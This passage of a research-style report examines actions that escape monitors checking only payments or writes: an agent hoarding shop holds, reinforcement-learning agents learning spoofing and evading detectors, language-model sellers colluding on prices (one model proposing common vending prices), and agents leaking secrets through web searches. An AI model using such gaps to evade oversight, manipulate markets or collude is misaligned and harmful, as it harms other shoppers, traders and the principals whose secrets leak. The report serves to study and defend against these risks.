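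Shops could measure the harm from their own records of when each hold began and ended and whether a sale followed. They could add up the time that items spent in holds that didn't lead to a sale. They could also count how often the same account renewed a hold on the same item. A human who forgot about a full cart would add nothing to the renewal count, because the holds would lapse, while Sato's agent would stand out within an hour or two.

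### What the seller can change

Whoever runs the user's monitor has little reason to protect other shoppers, so the seller bears much of the responsibility. The table compares several rules a seller could adopt, using an invented case where one agent tries to keep ten items on hold for six hours and takes a minute to renew each hold.

| Shop's rule | Holds placed | Item-minutes on hold | Cost to an honest shopper |
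|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute holds, renewable at once | 180 | 3,430 | Has to wait for other people's holds to end |
| 5-minute holds, renewable at once | 600 | 3,000 | Has less time to decide and pay |
| 20-minute holds, then an hour's wait before the same account can hold the same item | 50 | 1,000 | May lose the item after a slow decision |
| 20-minute holds, at most three items per account | 54 | 1,029 | Can't reserve a whole outfit |
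| No hold until payment | 0 | 0 | May lose the item while paying |

Shortening the holds takes away three-quarters of honest shoppers' time to decide but reduces the agent's total by only an eighth, because the agent renews more often. The 600 holds would, however, make it easier to detect.

Limits per account work better, as long as the agent has only one account. With four accounts, it could hold all ten items under the three-item limit, or switch between accounts so that the hour's wait made almost no difference. The shop could ask for a verified phone number or payment card to discourage this, but honest customers would then have to give more personal information to fill a cart.

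Reserving nothing until payment is the closest equivalent to SYN cookies, and some shops already do it. TALA's *Why can't I hold items in my cart?* explains that the clothing brand releases limited stock and that holds would prevent sales to other customers who may be waiting. Louis Vuitton remembers the contents of a customer's bag for 30 days, but its *How long is my online shopping bag saved for?* warns that this doesn't reserve the stock. Consigned By Design, a consignment shop whose goods are often one of a kind, like The RealReal's, has the same rule. Its *Add-to-Cart Policies* state that somebody else can buy an item until the customer has paid.

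Removing holds hurts shoppers more than SYN cookies hurt a network's users. An honest client can use any free piece of a server's memory, but a customer who loses the only handbag of its kind can't get another. Fast buyers also gain an advantage, and an agent with permission to pay would be among the fastest. A shop could limit the damage by copying servers that use SYN cookies only under heavy load. It could let everyone hold an item once, then stop allowing holds on any item for which an account had repeatedly renewed its hold without buying.

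Deposits let a shop keep offering holds while making them expensive to abuse. If a shop charged $5 for each hold and deducted it from the price of a completed purchase, Sato's agent would have spent $900 in six hours. An honest shopper who changed their mind once would lose $5, which would put many people off. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest shoppers, but the agent's user would lose only the temporary use of the money.

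Either kind would turn the hold into a payment, which a monitor that inspects only payments could check. For flights booked at least a week ahead, for example, US rules let an airline choose between holding the fare for 24 hours without payment and taking payment with a full refund available for 24 hours. An agent that needs approval only for payments could place the unpaid hold without approval, but would need approval to buy the refundable ticket.

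Sellers can also block agents altogether. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse over security, privacy and transparency concerns. Amazon also has a commercial motive, since it offers its own shopping assistant. The pet shop Chewy and the department store Neiman Marcus block some agents too. Blocks can be difficult to enforce. *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reports that users are finding ways around the policies of eBay and other sites.

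Blocking all agents also shuts out every customer who wanted an agent to buy something. Levine and colleagues argue that those customers will go to competitors, and their orders could be valuable. In Forter's data, the average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Levine and colleagues recommend controlling specific actions instead, for example by letting a verified agent browse but not create an account. A shop could use the same approach to let agents browse and buy but not renew a hold.

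Kohl's and Tapestry, which owns Coach, don't let agents complete purchases, and Delta doesn't let them buy tickets. These rules protect customers from orders they didn't want, but by themselves they would have made no difference to Sato's test, because Muse never tried to check out.

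## Orders and price announcements withdrawn before any trade

Other traders can see an unfilled order on a stock exchange and may change their own prices in response. If the person who placed the order always meant to cancel it, those traders have responded to demand that didn't exist. Sellers can similarly influence each other by announcing a price and withdrawing it before anyone pays it. Unfilled orders take nothing away from anyone, unlike holds, which harm other shoppers by taking goods off sale.

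### How spoofing works

Most stock and futures exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, such as "buy 300 shares at $10.00 or less". It stays in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will take. Traders can usually see how many shares others have offered to buy or sell at each price, and many take a long queue of buyers as a sign that the price will soon rise.

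Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 500 shares in an invented company. The best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.06, so she could sell at once for $5,000. She spoofs the market instead:

| Time | Event | In a record of trades? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | She places an order to buy 10,000 shares at $9.99 | No |
| 10:00:04 | Other buyers see the demand and raise the best bid to $10.04 | No |
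| 10:00:05 | She sells her 500 shares at $10.04 | Yes |
| 10:00:06 | She cancels the order for 10,000 shares | No |
| 10:00:30 | The best bid falls back to $10.00 | No |

She receives $5,020, $20 more than she otherwise would have, and the buyer overpays by the same amount. A program that did this a thousand times a day would make $20,000.

A record of completed trades contains only the third row, an ordinary sale of 500 shares at a price between the earlier bid and ask. To detect the spoofing, a monitor also needs the first and fourth rows and must be able to link all three to the same trader. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that public market data are not enough, because they are anonymous and nobody can connect two orders to the same trader. Byrd also cites an experiment in which a neural network received only data on completed trades. It could detect a "pump and dump",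 in which a trader drives up the price of something she owns and then sells it, but not spoofing.

The large order carries some risk. While it is in the book, anyone may sell to her at $9.99, and she could end up paying $99,900 for shares she doesn't want. She therefore places it just below the best bid, where it remains non-binding until sellers have used up the higher bids and reach it.

### From recording trades to recording orders

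In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, made spoofing illegal in futures markets. Spoofing is making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, so a trader can break the law without completing a trade. For shares, regulators rely on older, more general rules against manipulation and fraud.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, applies it to more than false impressions of demand. According to Byrd, the CFTC's guidance also covers other purposes, such as overloading a system that distributes prices or delaying other people's trades. Those harms are closer to a SYN flood than to a deception, since they would occur even if nobody believed the orders.

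The CFTC resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, according to Byrd, including a record $920 million settlement. In that case, the CFTC found that over about eight years, traders on JPMorgan Chase's precious-metals and Treasury desks had placed hundreds of thousands of futures orders that they intended to cancel. The bank paid a $436 million penalty, gave up $172 million in profits and paid $312 million in restitution for other traders' losses.

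The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in July 2016, requires exchanges and brokers to look for such orders. An earlier directive required firms to report suspicious transactions, and they now have to report suspicious orders too, including any that the trader later changed or cancelled. In the example, a broker could report the order for 10,000 shares even if the trader never sold her 500.

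For shares and options, the United States went further and set out to record every order. The *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the history. For decades, SEC staff sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which an electronic version replaced in the late 1980s. After a legal settlement in 1996, the brokers' self-regulatory body built a continuous record of orders in Nasdaq shares, and several options exchanges built one after a similar settlement in 2000. None of these records covered the whole market, so a trader who placed misleading orders on one exchange and sold on another could leave half of the pattern in each of two databases.

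In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges and the self-regulatory body to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It was complete by July 2024 and is now regulators' only source of information on individual orders across markets.

The trail's designers planned for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, or roughly 610 billion per trading day in 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

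Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026), revised in March, reduces the 2026 budget from about $156 million to $147.0 million, of which $77.5 million is for cloud hosting. At the 2024 volume, the revised budget comes to about 95 cents per million events. Recording a non-binding action can thus be extremely cheap, and the total is large only because so many are recorded. The budget leaves out what brokers spend on reporting and what regulators spend on investigating.

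Much of the saving on the consolidated audit trail comes from storing and processing less data. A federal court invalidated the trail's funding plan in July 2025 but suspended its decision to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, and the SEC began cutting costs in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). Further amendments in March 2026 shortened how long the trail keeps data and dropped some processing. The SEC expects these amendments to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports.

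Privacy concerns have also reduced the information in the audit trail. In January 2026 the SEC let the trail's operators delete customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so investigators have to consult other systems to find out who was behind an order. The American Securities Association, a trade group, had objected that keeping so much investor information in one place would attract hackers and allow surveillance without a warrant.

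On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that brokers and exchanges would still have to supply substantially the same information. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, and the SEC hasn't said when it will decide.

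### Agents that learn to manipulate a market

JPMorgan's traders manipulated the market deliberately. Several researchers have asked whether a program trained only to make money would learn to do so by itself. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards those that lead to more reward.

In an early example, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) simulates an investor moving around a small grid in which each square is a level of portfolio growth. One square is blocked because too few people are trading a contract the investor wants. The investor can't get through by buying honestly, but it can move the obstacle by spoofing. From one starting square, it takes four steps to reach its target honestly and two if it spoofs.

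When spoofing cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most squares. When a fine raised the investor's cost of spoofing from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions were among the best. The researchers also made spoofing unreliable, and it remained among the best actions in several squares even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten. But they had supplied spoofing as a ready-made action and assumed that it worked, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would discover it.

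Byrd gave an agent only the means to spoof. The simulated market contained 500 traders who bid more or less at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price differed from their own estimate of the asset's value, and 10 fast traders, the only group a spoofer could fool because they predicted prices from the order book.

Byrd first built a detector, a neural network that takes in a trader's last 20 actions and produces a score between 0 and 1. It takes in a series of actions because the same actions can be spoofing in one sequence and innocent in another. Buying shares, placing three low buy orders, selling the shares and then cancelling the three orders fits the pattern in the example above. The same eight actions no longer fit it if the trader cancels one order before selling, places the other two afterwards and then buys. Byrd trained the detector on simulated traders,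 including a program written to spoof. For each action, the detector used only whether it was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling.

On roughly half a million new sequences, of which about 17,000 were spoofing, the detector missed one and wrongly flagged 36. Another version did almost as well when given only whether each action was an order or a cancellation, so the spoofing program must have been distinguishable by its cancelling alone. Detection would be much harder on a real exchange, where honest firms also cancel orders all day.

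Byrd then trained several agents to maximise profit. One could only buy or sell at the current price or do nothing, so it never had a waiting order to cancel. Another could also leave orders waiting in the book and cancel them. Byrd used the detector to train two more agents. One had its reward for a profitable sale multiplied by one minus the detector's score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as only $10. The other became less likely to choose an action if adding it to the recent sequence of actions would raise the score.

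| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't place waiting orders or cancel | $405 | 0.000 | –$1,776 |
| All actions, no guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | –$756,587 |
| All actions, detector reduces reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | –$86,130 |
| All actions, detector influences choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | –$83,964 |

The column for fast traders excludes the trader with the quickest connection to the exchange. The agent with no guidance learned to spoof, although nothing in its reward was tied to spoofing. It also had rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody filled its large orders by accident.

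The restricted agent could not cancel orders, yet it made money on 95% of days without spoofing. However, it earned less than a hundredth of what the spoofing agent did, so a firm would accept the restriction only if it were required to.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents learned not to spoof. Their detector scores support this, but the last column gives some reason for doubt, because the fast traders lost about 47 times as much to the better guided agent as to the restricted one. Waiting orders may simply be a better way to trade, or the agent may have found a way to mislead the fast traders that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

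### Manipulation through completed trades

A newer experiment didn't involve cancelled orders at all. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, used a simulated market in which every purchase raises the price and every sale lowers it. Buying *v* units changes the price by

0.0001 × *v*^0.1

so a purchase of ten units moves the price only 26% more than a purchase of one. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large sales that barely push it down. Each trade also has a cost that grows with its size, which limits how far anyone can take this.

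The agent traded 21 times per episode and had to finish with no holdings. It was given the time, the price and its own holdings, but not the formula. After 500 practice episodes, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that had the right equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from either 500 or 5,000 simulated trading records. They ran each strategy in 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility (how much the price moves by chance).

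No method made a reliable profit at the highest level, which was based on Microsoft's shares. At the middle level, the agent earned a small but statistically significant 0.0005 per episode. The conventional method averaged a loss of about 0.26 with 500 records and a gain of 0.0001 with 5,000. That gain is doubtful because only 5% of the repetitions produced a significant result, about as many as expected by chance. At the lowest level, the agent again earned 0.0005, but the conventional method earned 0.0013 with 5,000 records.

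Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that a learning agent can discover how to manipulate a market without a model of it, and with less data than a method that has one. Their reward formula weakens this conclusion somewhat. At each step, the agent's reward is the price times the number of units bought, minus a cost, so it earns reward for buying whether or not the purchase leads to a profit. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first instead. Because the agent had to finish with no holdings, either habit became a complete round trip. The agent may therefore not have worked out the whole scheme from profit alone.

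The experiment limits what can be concluded from Byrd's restricted agent. Preventing the agent from cancelling orders removed spoofing, but in this market an agent that cannot cancel could still manipulate the price through a series of small purchases followed by a large sale. Every step would appear in a record of trades.

### Honest cancellations and the problem of intent

The main objection to monitoring orders is that most cancelled orders are legitimate. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earns the difference. It has to replace its orders whenever the price moves, or somebody will trade with it at the old price. On US stock exchanges, traders cancel well over 90% of orders. Options have even more updates. The SEC counted a median of 8.8 billion option quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. If regulators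 punished cancelling itself, market makers would offer worse prices or stop offering them, and ordinary investors would pay more.

Under US law, the legality of such an order therefore depends on what the trader intended when placing it. Courts have been able to determine this for programs that a person designed. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, in the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank ban. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders had filled 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that the software was meant to keep the large orders from being filled.

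Nobody designed the strategy of Byrd's unguided agent, so there would be no programmer to call as a witness. The CFTC says reckless trading isn't spoofing, and Byrd infers that an agent that learns to spoof by accident may not break the ban. If so, firms would have a reason not to look closely at how their agents make money.

European law depends less on intent. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply or demand, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. Regulators can apply this test to a learned policy without deciding whether it intended anything. They still need a way to distinguish a misleading order from one that an honest trader placed and then cancelled after changing their mind.

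A tester could check a trading policy for spoofing by running it twice in a simulated market, once normally and once with its large orders hidden from other traders. Hiding an honest order to buy 10,000 shares should do the buyer little harm and may even help, because sellers won't raise their prices in anticipation, but hiding a spoof order makes it worthless. If the policy's profit disappears in the second run, the profit depended on other traders' reactions to those orders. A firm that saw this result and kept using the policy could no longer claim that the spoofing was an accident.

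Such a test takes time, and an exchange has to deal with orders as they arrive. It might look for suspicious patterns, limit how many orders a trader can place for each trade, or charge for cancellations. The EU requires exchanges to set a limit of the second kind, using this ratio:

(*orders* ÷ *trades*) – 1

They calculate it separately for the number of orders and the volume. The next table applies it to the spoofer from the first example and to an invented market maker. The market maker places an order for 100 shares, replaces it 49 times as the price moves, and then trades once.

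| | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio by number of orders | 1 | 49 |
| Ratio by volume | 20 | 49 |
| Cost of a fee of 0.2 cents per cancelled share | $20.00 | $9.80 |
| Gain before the fee | $20 | about $3 |

Any limit strict enough to stop this spoofer would stop the market maker first. A limit on a running total works better against traders who flood an exchange with messages, because in that case the harm comes from the number of orders itself.

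The fee removes the spoofer's gain, but it costs the market maker more than three times what it earned. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' fine worked better because it applied only to manipulative actions, but an exchange can't target those until it has identified them. Italy tried a compromise in 2013, a 0.02% tax on orders that traders cancelled or changed within half a second, which applied once these made up a large enough share of a trader's orders. At that rate, cancelling a $99,900 order would cost almost exactly the spoofer's $20 gain, but she would have paid nothing because she waited six seconds to cancel.

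Pattern detection is the only one of these methods that can tell the two traders apart, because it uses the order of their actions. But it can produce many false alarms. If one sequence in 10,000 is spoofing and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, investigators will get about 100 false alarms for each real case. At the false-positive rate in Byrd's simulation, they would get fewer than one, but detection is unlikely to be as easy in a real market. Spoofers also adapt. Byrd cites a study in which researchers trained a spoofing agent to evade a detector by making its activity resemble market making.

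An exchange could reasonably combine a loose limit to prevent flooding, pattern detection to choose cases to investigate, and large fines for confirmed cases. It probably shouldn't block orders automatically based on a detector's score, because many of the blocked traders would be honest.

### Airline fares that never went on sale

A spoofer risks having someone accept her order before she cancels it, but a seller who announces a price for next month doesn't take that risk, since nobody can buy at that price yet. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and don't bind the sender.

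Cheap talk can still change what people do if the sender and receiver share some interests. Suppose two airlines each sell 100 seats a day on a route at $200, so each takes in $20,000. If both charged $240 and each sold 90 seats, each would take in $21,600. But if one raises its fare alone and loses 60 passengers a day to the other, its revenue falls to $9,600, a loss of $10,400 for each day it waits for its rival to follow.

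An announcement removes this risk. The airline says that its fare will be $240 in two weeks and watches what its rival does. If the rival announces the same fare, both go ahead. If not, the airline withdraws the announcement and loses nothing. Either airline could still cut its fare afterwards to win passengers, but each would expect the other to respond within hours, so neither would expect to gain much.

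In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight large airlines for negotiating fares through announcements they could withdraw before anyone bought a ticket. It also sued the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected the airlines' fares and distributed them to travel agents and other airlines. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy a ticket at that fare. According to the department, an airline would file an increase with a first ticket date some weeks away, and others would match it, file a different amount or ignore it. The airlines then moved the dates and changed the fares until they agreed, or withdrew the increase.

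Airlines could also threaten each other. If a rival cut a fare on one route, an airline could file a low fare on a route that mattered to the rival, using matching codes or dates to link the two. Once the rival withdrew its cut, the airline withdrew its low fare. The department estimated that these practices cost travellers more than $1 billion between 1988 and 1992.

Many of these fares sold no tickets, and the airlines used those fares to negotiate. A monitor with only the record of ticket sales would have found just that several airlines charged similar fares and raised them at about the same time, which can also happen when fuel becomes more expensive.

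The airlines denied fixing prices and argued that advance notice helped travellers plan. They settled before trial, so no court decided whether the announcements amounted to an agreement. Under the settlements, the last of which came in 1994, they mostly had to stop attaching first ticket dates to fares. Like the restriction on Byrd's agent, this remedy removed an action, so nobody had to judge the intention behind each use of it.

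It seems to have worked less well than it did for Byrd. The economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement. Airlines could still raise a fare on a Friday evening, when few people were booking, and withdraw the increase by Monday if no other airline had matched it. They risked losing some sales over the weekend, so signaling now had a small cost.

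### Price messages between language models

Language models can also set prices, and they may be able to message each other while doing so. The effect of those messages has to be measured against what the models do without them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The models settled on prices above the competitive level even though they couldn't communicate. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

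Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), tested how communication affects collusion. Sellers run by language models offered goods in a simulated market where buyers and sellers could both name prices at any time. In some runs, the sellers could also send each other messages, which did not bind them to any price. Those sellers colluded more. The tendency to collude differed between models, and it changed when the researchers added supervision or an authority figure who pressed the sellers for results.

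Models may also start such conversations themselves. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, reported on a contest in which several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its three competitors, and they agreed on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. This is an anecdote, so it can't be used to estimate how often models do this or how much the emails raised prices.

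Reading the messages would have exposed the vending-machine arrangement, because the models wrote in plain English, but a payment monitor would have recorded only ordinary sales at $2.50. Reading messages would not have helped in the earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues, where the sellers sent none. Overseers therefore also have to compare model sellers' prices with an estimate of competitive prices, which requires information about costs and demand that the sellers' own records may not contain.

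## Queries and reads that disclose information

Other people can see search queries, just as they could see spoofed orders and announced fares, though designers of agents tend to class a search as a read-only action. The search engine's operator learns what was asked, when, and often who asked.

An agent that reads a confidential file may also leak part of it later in something it writes. For example, Chen and colleagues' agent found an API key in a set of logs and could have included it in a message to coworkers, which a monitor might inspect. If an agent instead includes the key in a web search, it both obtains and discloses the key through reads, and a monitor that exempts read-only actions inspects neither.

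### What HTTP means by a safe request

Browsers and agents fetch web pages using a protocol called HTTP. Each request has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. The HTTP standard classes GET, but not POST, as "safe", which means that it is essentially read-only and the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Search engine crawlers rely on this distinction when they follow links automatically.

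The definition covers what the client asks for, but the server may still do other things. The current standard, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke's *RFC 9110* (2022), gives two examples. Most servers log every request, and following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Both requests count as safe because the client didn't ask for the log entry or the charge. Calling a request safe therefore helps settle who is responsible for its side effects, but doesn't guarantee that it has none.

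A safe request can also carry a lot of information. The draft standard *The HTTP QUERY Method* (IETF, 2025), which the reference site http.dev now lists among the numbered HTTP specifications, describes a method that is explicitly safe but sends the query text in the request body, as POST does. A monitor that allowed every safe method without checking it would allow a request designed to send content to someone else's server.

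In May 2005, Google released Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Jason Fried of 37signals, which made web-based office software, warned in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page. Some of those links deleted things. According to eWeek, a few users of 37signals' products complained about deleted accounts, and the company began blocking the accelerator.

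Some of these links had an approval gate, a confirmation box that a browser script displayed when a user clicked "delete." The accelerator requested the link's address directly instead of clicking, so it skipped the box and triggered the deletion, as Fried explained in a passage that Gruber (2005) quotes. An agent that sends its own web requests, without operating a browser window, would also skip such a box.

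Under the standard at the time, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, so Google's defenders could blame the sites. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, replied that a companion standard allows exceptions to "SHOULD NOT" for good reasons. The programmer Ian Bicking thought it unrealistic to expect the owners of old, unmaintained sites to repair them, and noticed that a later version of the accelerator seemed to avoid links containing variables. The accounts were gone regardless of who was at fault, and an agent today may still come across a site where following a link changes data.

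The accelerator would have had effects even if every site had followed the standard. Gruber complained that it would distort publishers' statistics because it requested pages that nobody read. The accelerator also gave Google information about its users. Google (2005) explained in an October privacy notice that its servers received and logged users' unencrypted web requests, and that a page's address might contain personal information.

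### Three searches by a bakery

Several harmless-looking queries can together give away a secret, which researchers call the mosaic effect. In an invented case, a bakery company asks an agent to plan the closure of its only factory, in Wakefield. The plan is confidential. After reading the company's accounts, the agent makes three web searches:

1. redundancy consultation rules for more than 100 employees
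2. commercial property agents in Wakefield
3. wholesale bread suppliers delivering to Leeds and York

None of these searches mentions a closure. Employers look up redundancy rules for many reasons, property agents also let shops, and a busy bakery may need to buy in bread. But the searches all come from the same company's network, so the search engine's operator can link them.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the factory will close, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each search is six times as likely to come from a bakery that is closing its factory as from one that isn't. If the searches are otherwise independent, the odds multiply:

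1/99 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216/99

Any one search raises the probability from 1% to about 6%. Two raise it to 27%, and all three raise it to 69%. A monitor that judged each search alone would find a 6% risk three times and probably allow all three. A wholesaler that then obtained the information could charge the bakery more, knowing that the bakery would soon have no bread of its own to sell.

### How much agents' searches give away

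In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in agents that combine a company's private documents with public web searches. They built 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which each answer is needed for the next question. For example, an agent might have to learn from a retailer's internal files that its traffic grew 15%, then look for a public document that contains the same figure. Most chains mix private and public documents. The private ones describe fictional companies, and the public ones come from a fixed collection that stands in for the web.

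A second language model plays an observer, such as the company running the search service. It receives the agent's web searches in order. It doesn't get the private documents, the agent's searches within them, its reasoning or its answers. The researchers then measure the leak in several ways:

- **Intent leakage.** The observer guesses which questions the agent was researching, and a judge model scores how close the guesses are.
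- **Answer leakage.** The observer gets a list of questions about the company's private documents and answers at least one correctly.
- **Full-information leakage.** The observer gets no questions and still states at least one private fact correctly.
- **Privacy leakage.** At least one of the observer's answers or claims is fully or partly correct. This is the headline measure.

They tested six open models on 344 tasks about a company kept out of the training data. They then repeated the test, this time describing the risk to the agent and instructing it to avoid that risk.

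| Model | Whole tasks solved | Intent leakage | Privacy leakage | Privacy leakage with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 19.1% | 17.9% |

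Leakage was lower on the stricter measures. Full-information leakage ranged from 2.3% for Gemma4 to 14.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma4 solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so doing the work well doesn't seem to require leaking. The instruction helped Gemma4 a great deal but didn't help StepFun. Where it helped, it seems mainly to have made the agent search the web less, with little change to the wording of the searches.

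These percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary agent leaks private details. Gurung and colleagues wanted tasks likely to make an agent include such details in its searches, so they dropped a candidate question if a model's trial searches for it never included the detail from the previous step. Their observer also gets every search, already sorted by task, whereas a real search company would have to separate one employee's project from the office's other searches. But a real observer may also know things about the company that the searches don't contain.

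The researchers also tried to train the leak away. They began by training Qwen3-4B with rewards only for finding the right documents. It solved more tasks, but it also searched more and leaked more. They then added a penalty based on a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability *P* that a set of searches leaks something private. Each time the agent sends a new batch of searches, the penalty is the larger of two amounts:

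*direct* = max(0, *P*(new) – 0.5)

*mosaic* = max(0, *P*(recent and new) – max(*P*(recent), 0.5))

The first amount penalises a batch that leaks by itself, and the second penalises one that completes a leak. If the classifier's estimates for the bakery matched the observer's, the agent would receive no penalty for the first two searches. The third would have a direct penalty of zero, because its own probability is only 6%, but a mosaic penalty of 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19. "Recent" covers only the current question in the chain and the one before it, so an agent could still avoid a penalty by spreading a leak over a longer period.

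Gurung and colleagues also tested redaction, in which a program deletes names, figures and similar details from each search before it is sent. One version deletes only details that have appeared in the private documents, and a stricter version deletes such details whether or not they have appeared there.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Whole tasks solved | Web searches per task | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
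| Original | 48.7% | 3.8 | 34.0% |
| Original, private details redacted | 48.8% | 3.9 | 11.6% |
| Original, all such details redacted | 42.5% | 4.3 | 3.8% |
| Trained on the task only | 59.3% | 7.4 | 51.8% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 58.1% | 5.1 | 6.5% |
| Trained with the penalty, private details redacted | 57.5% | 5.2 | 2.0% |

Both parts of the penalty mattered. Leakage was 15.1% with the direct penalty alone and 14.5% with a penalty only on combinations. The trained agent still searched the web more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%.

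Redaction needs no training, and the milder version removed about two-thirds of the original model's leakage without measurably worsening its work. But redaction would have done little to protect the bakery, because even if a program deleted "Wakefield", "Leeds" and "York", the agent would still be asking about redundancies, property agents and wholesale bread.

The same weakness appears when the observer is more capable. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers replaced their usual observer and judge with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Privacy leakage for the privacy-trained agent rose from 7.3% to 14.3%, still far below the original agent's 52.0%, but intent leakage rose from 19.0% to 75.7%. Training had taught the agent to hide individual facts better than the subject of its research. That is a large improvement for a company that wants to hide last year's traffic growth, but the bakery and the company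 looking at a shipyard in Bergen need to hide the subject itself.

The classifier could also serve as a monitor that blocks searches, but it would make many mistakes. It caught 76.3% of the leaking sets of searches in the test data, and 62.5% of the sets it flagged were real leaks. Given the share of test sets that leaked, it must have flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. It also works from a list of the private facts it protects, so a company would have to give the monitor its secrets.

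### Text typed into a form and never submitted

A script on a web page can read each form field as a person types and send its contents elsewhere without their knowledge, even if they never submit the form. In *Leaky Forms*, Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened. In May and June 2021, they sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. The browser looked for email and password fields, filled them in at a human typing speed and left without submitting the form.

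The researchers searched the outgoing traffic for the email address, including encoded or hashed copies. Hashing gives little protection because the same address usually produces the same hash, which lets advertising companies recognise a person across sites. The researchers counted only addresses sent to tracking companies, to exclude innocent uses such as checking whether a username was free.

Trackers collected the address on 1,844 sites in the visit from Frankfurt and 2,950 in the visit from New York, or about 3% and 5% of the sites where the browser could fill in a form. Some trackers sent the address one character at a time. On 52 sites, scripts that record visitors' sessions also collected passwords, apparently by accident. Nearly all of these came from Yandex, which fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

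Refusing consent made little difference. Among sites with a recognisable cookie notice, 202 leaked addresses in the European visit when the browser ignored the notice, and 201 did when it rejected all data collection.

The browser had used a different address for each site, so the researchers could trace any email they received to a site. In the six weeks after the desktop visits, 88 sites sent them 290 emails, mostly offering a discount or inviting them back. Several site owners, including the company behind the project-planning site Trello, hadn't known about the collection and removed it when the researchers asked. Some of the other leaks had stopped by February 2022, so the counts describe the web in 2021 and may be very inaccurate today.

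An agent is likely to abandon far more forms than a person. Shops often reveal the delivery charge only after a customer has entered an address, so an agent comparing prices may fill in the same details at 20 shops and buy from one. In the New York visit, 15.1% of the shopping sites with an email field leaked the email address to trackers. At that rate, about three of the 20 shops would leak the user's email address, and a monitor that checked only submitted forms would inspect just one of the 20 forms.

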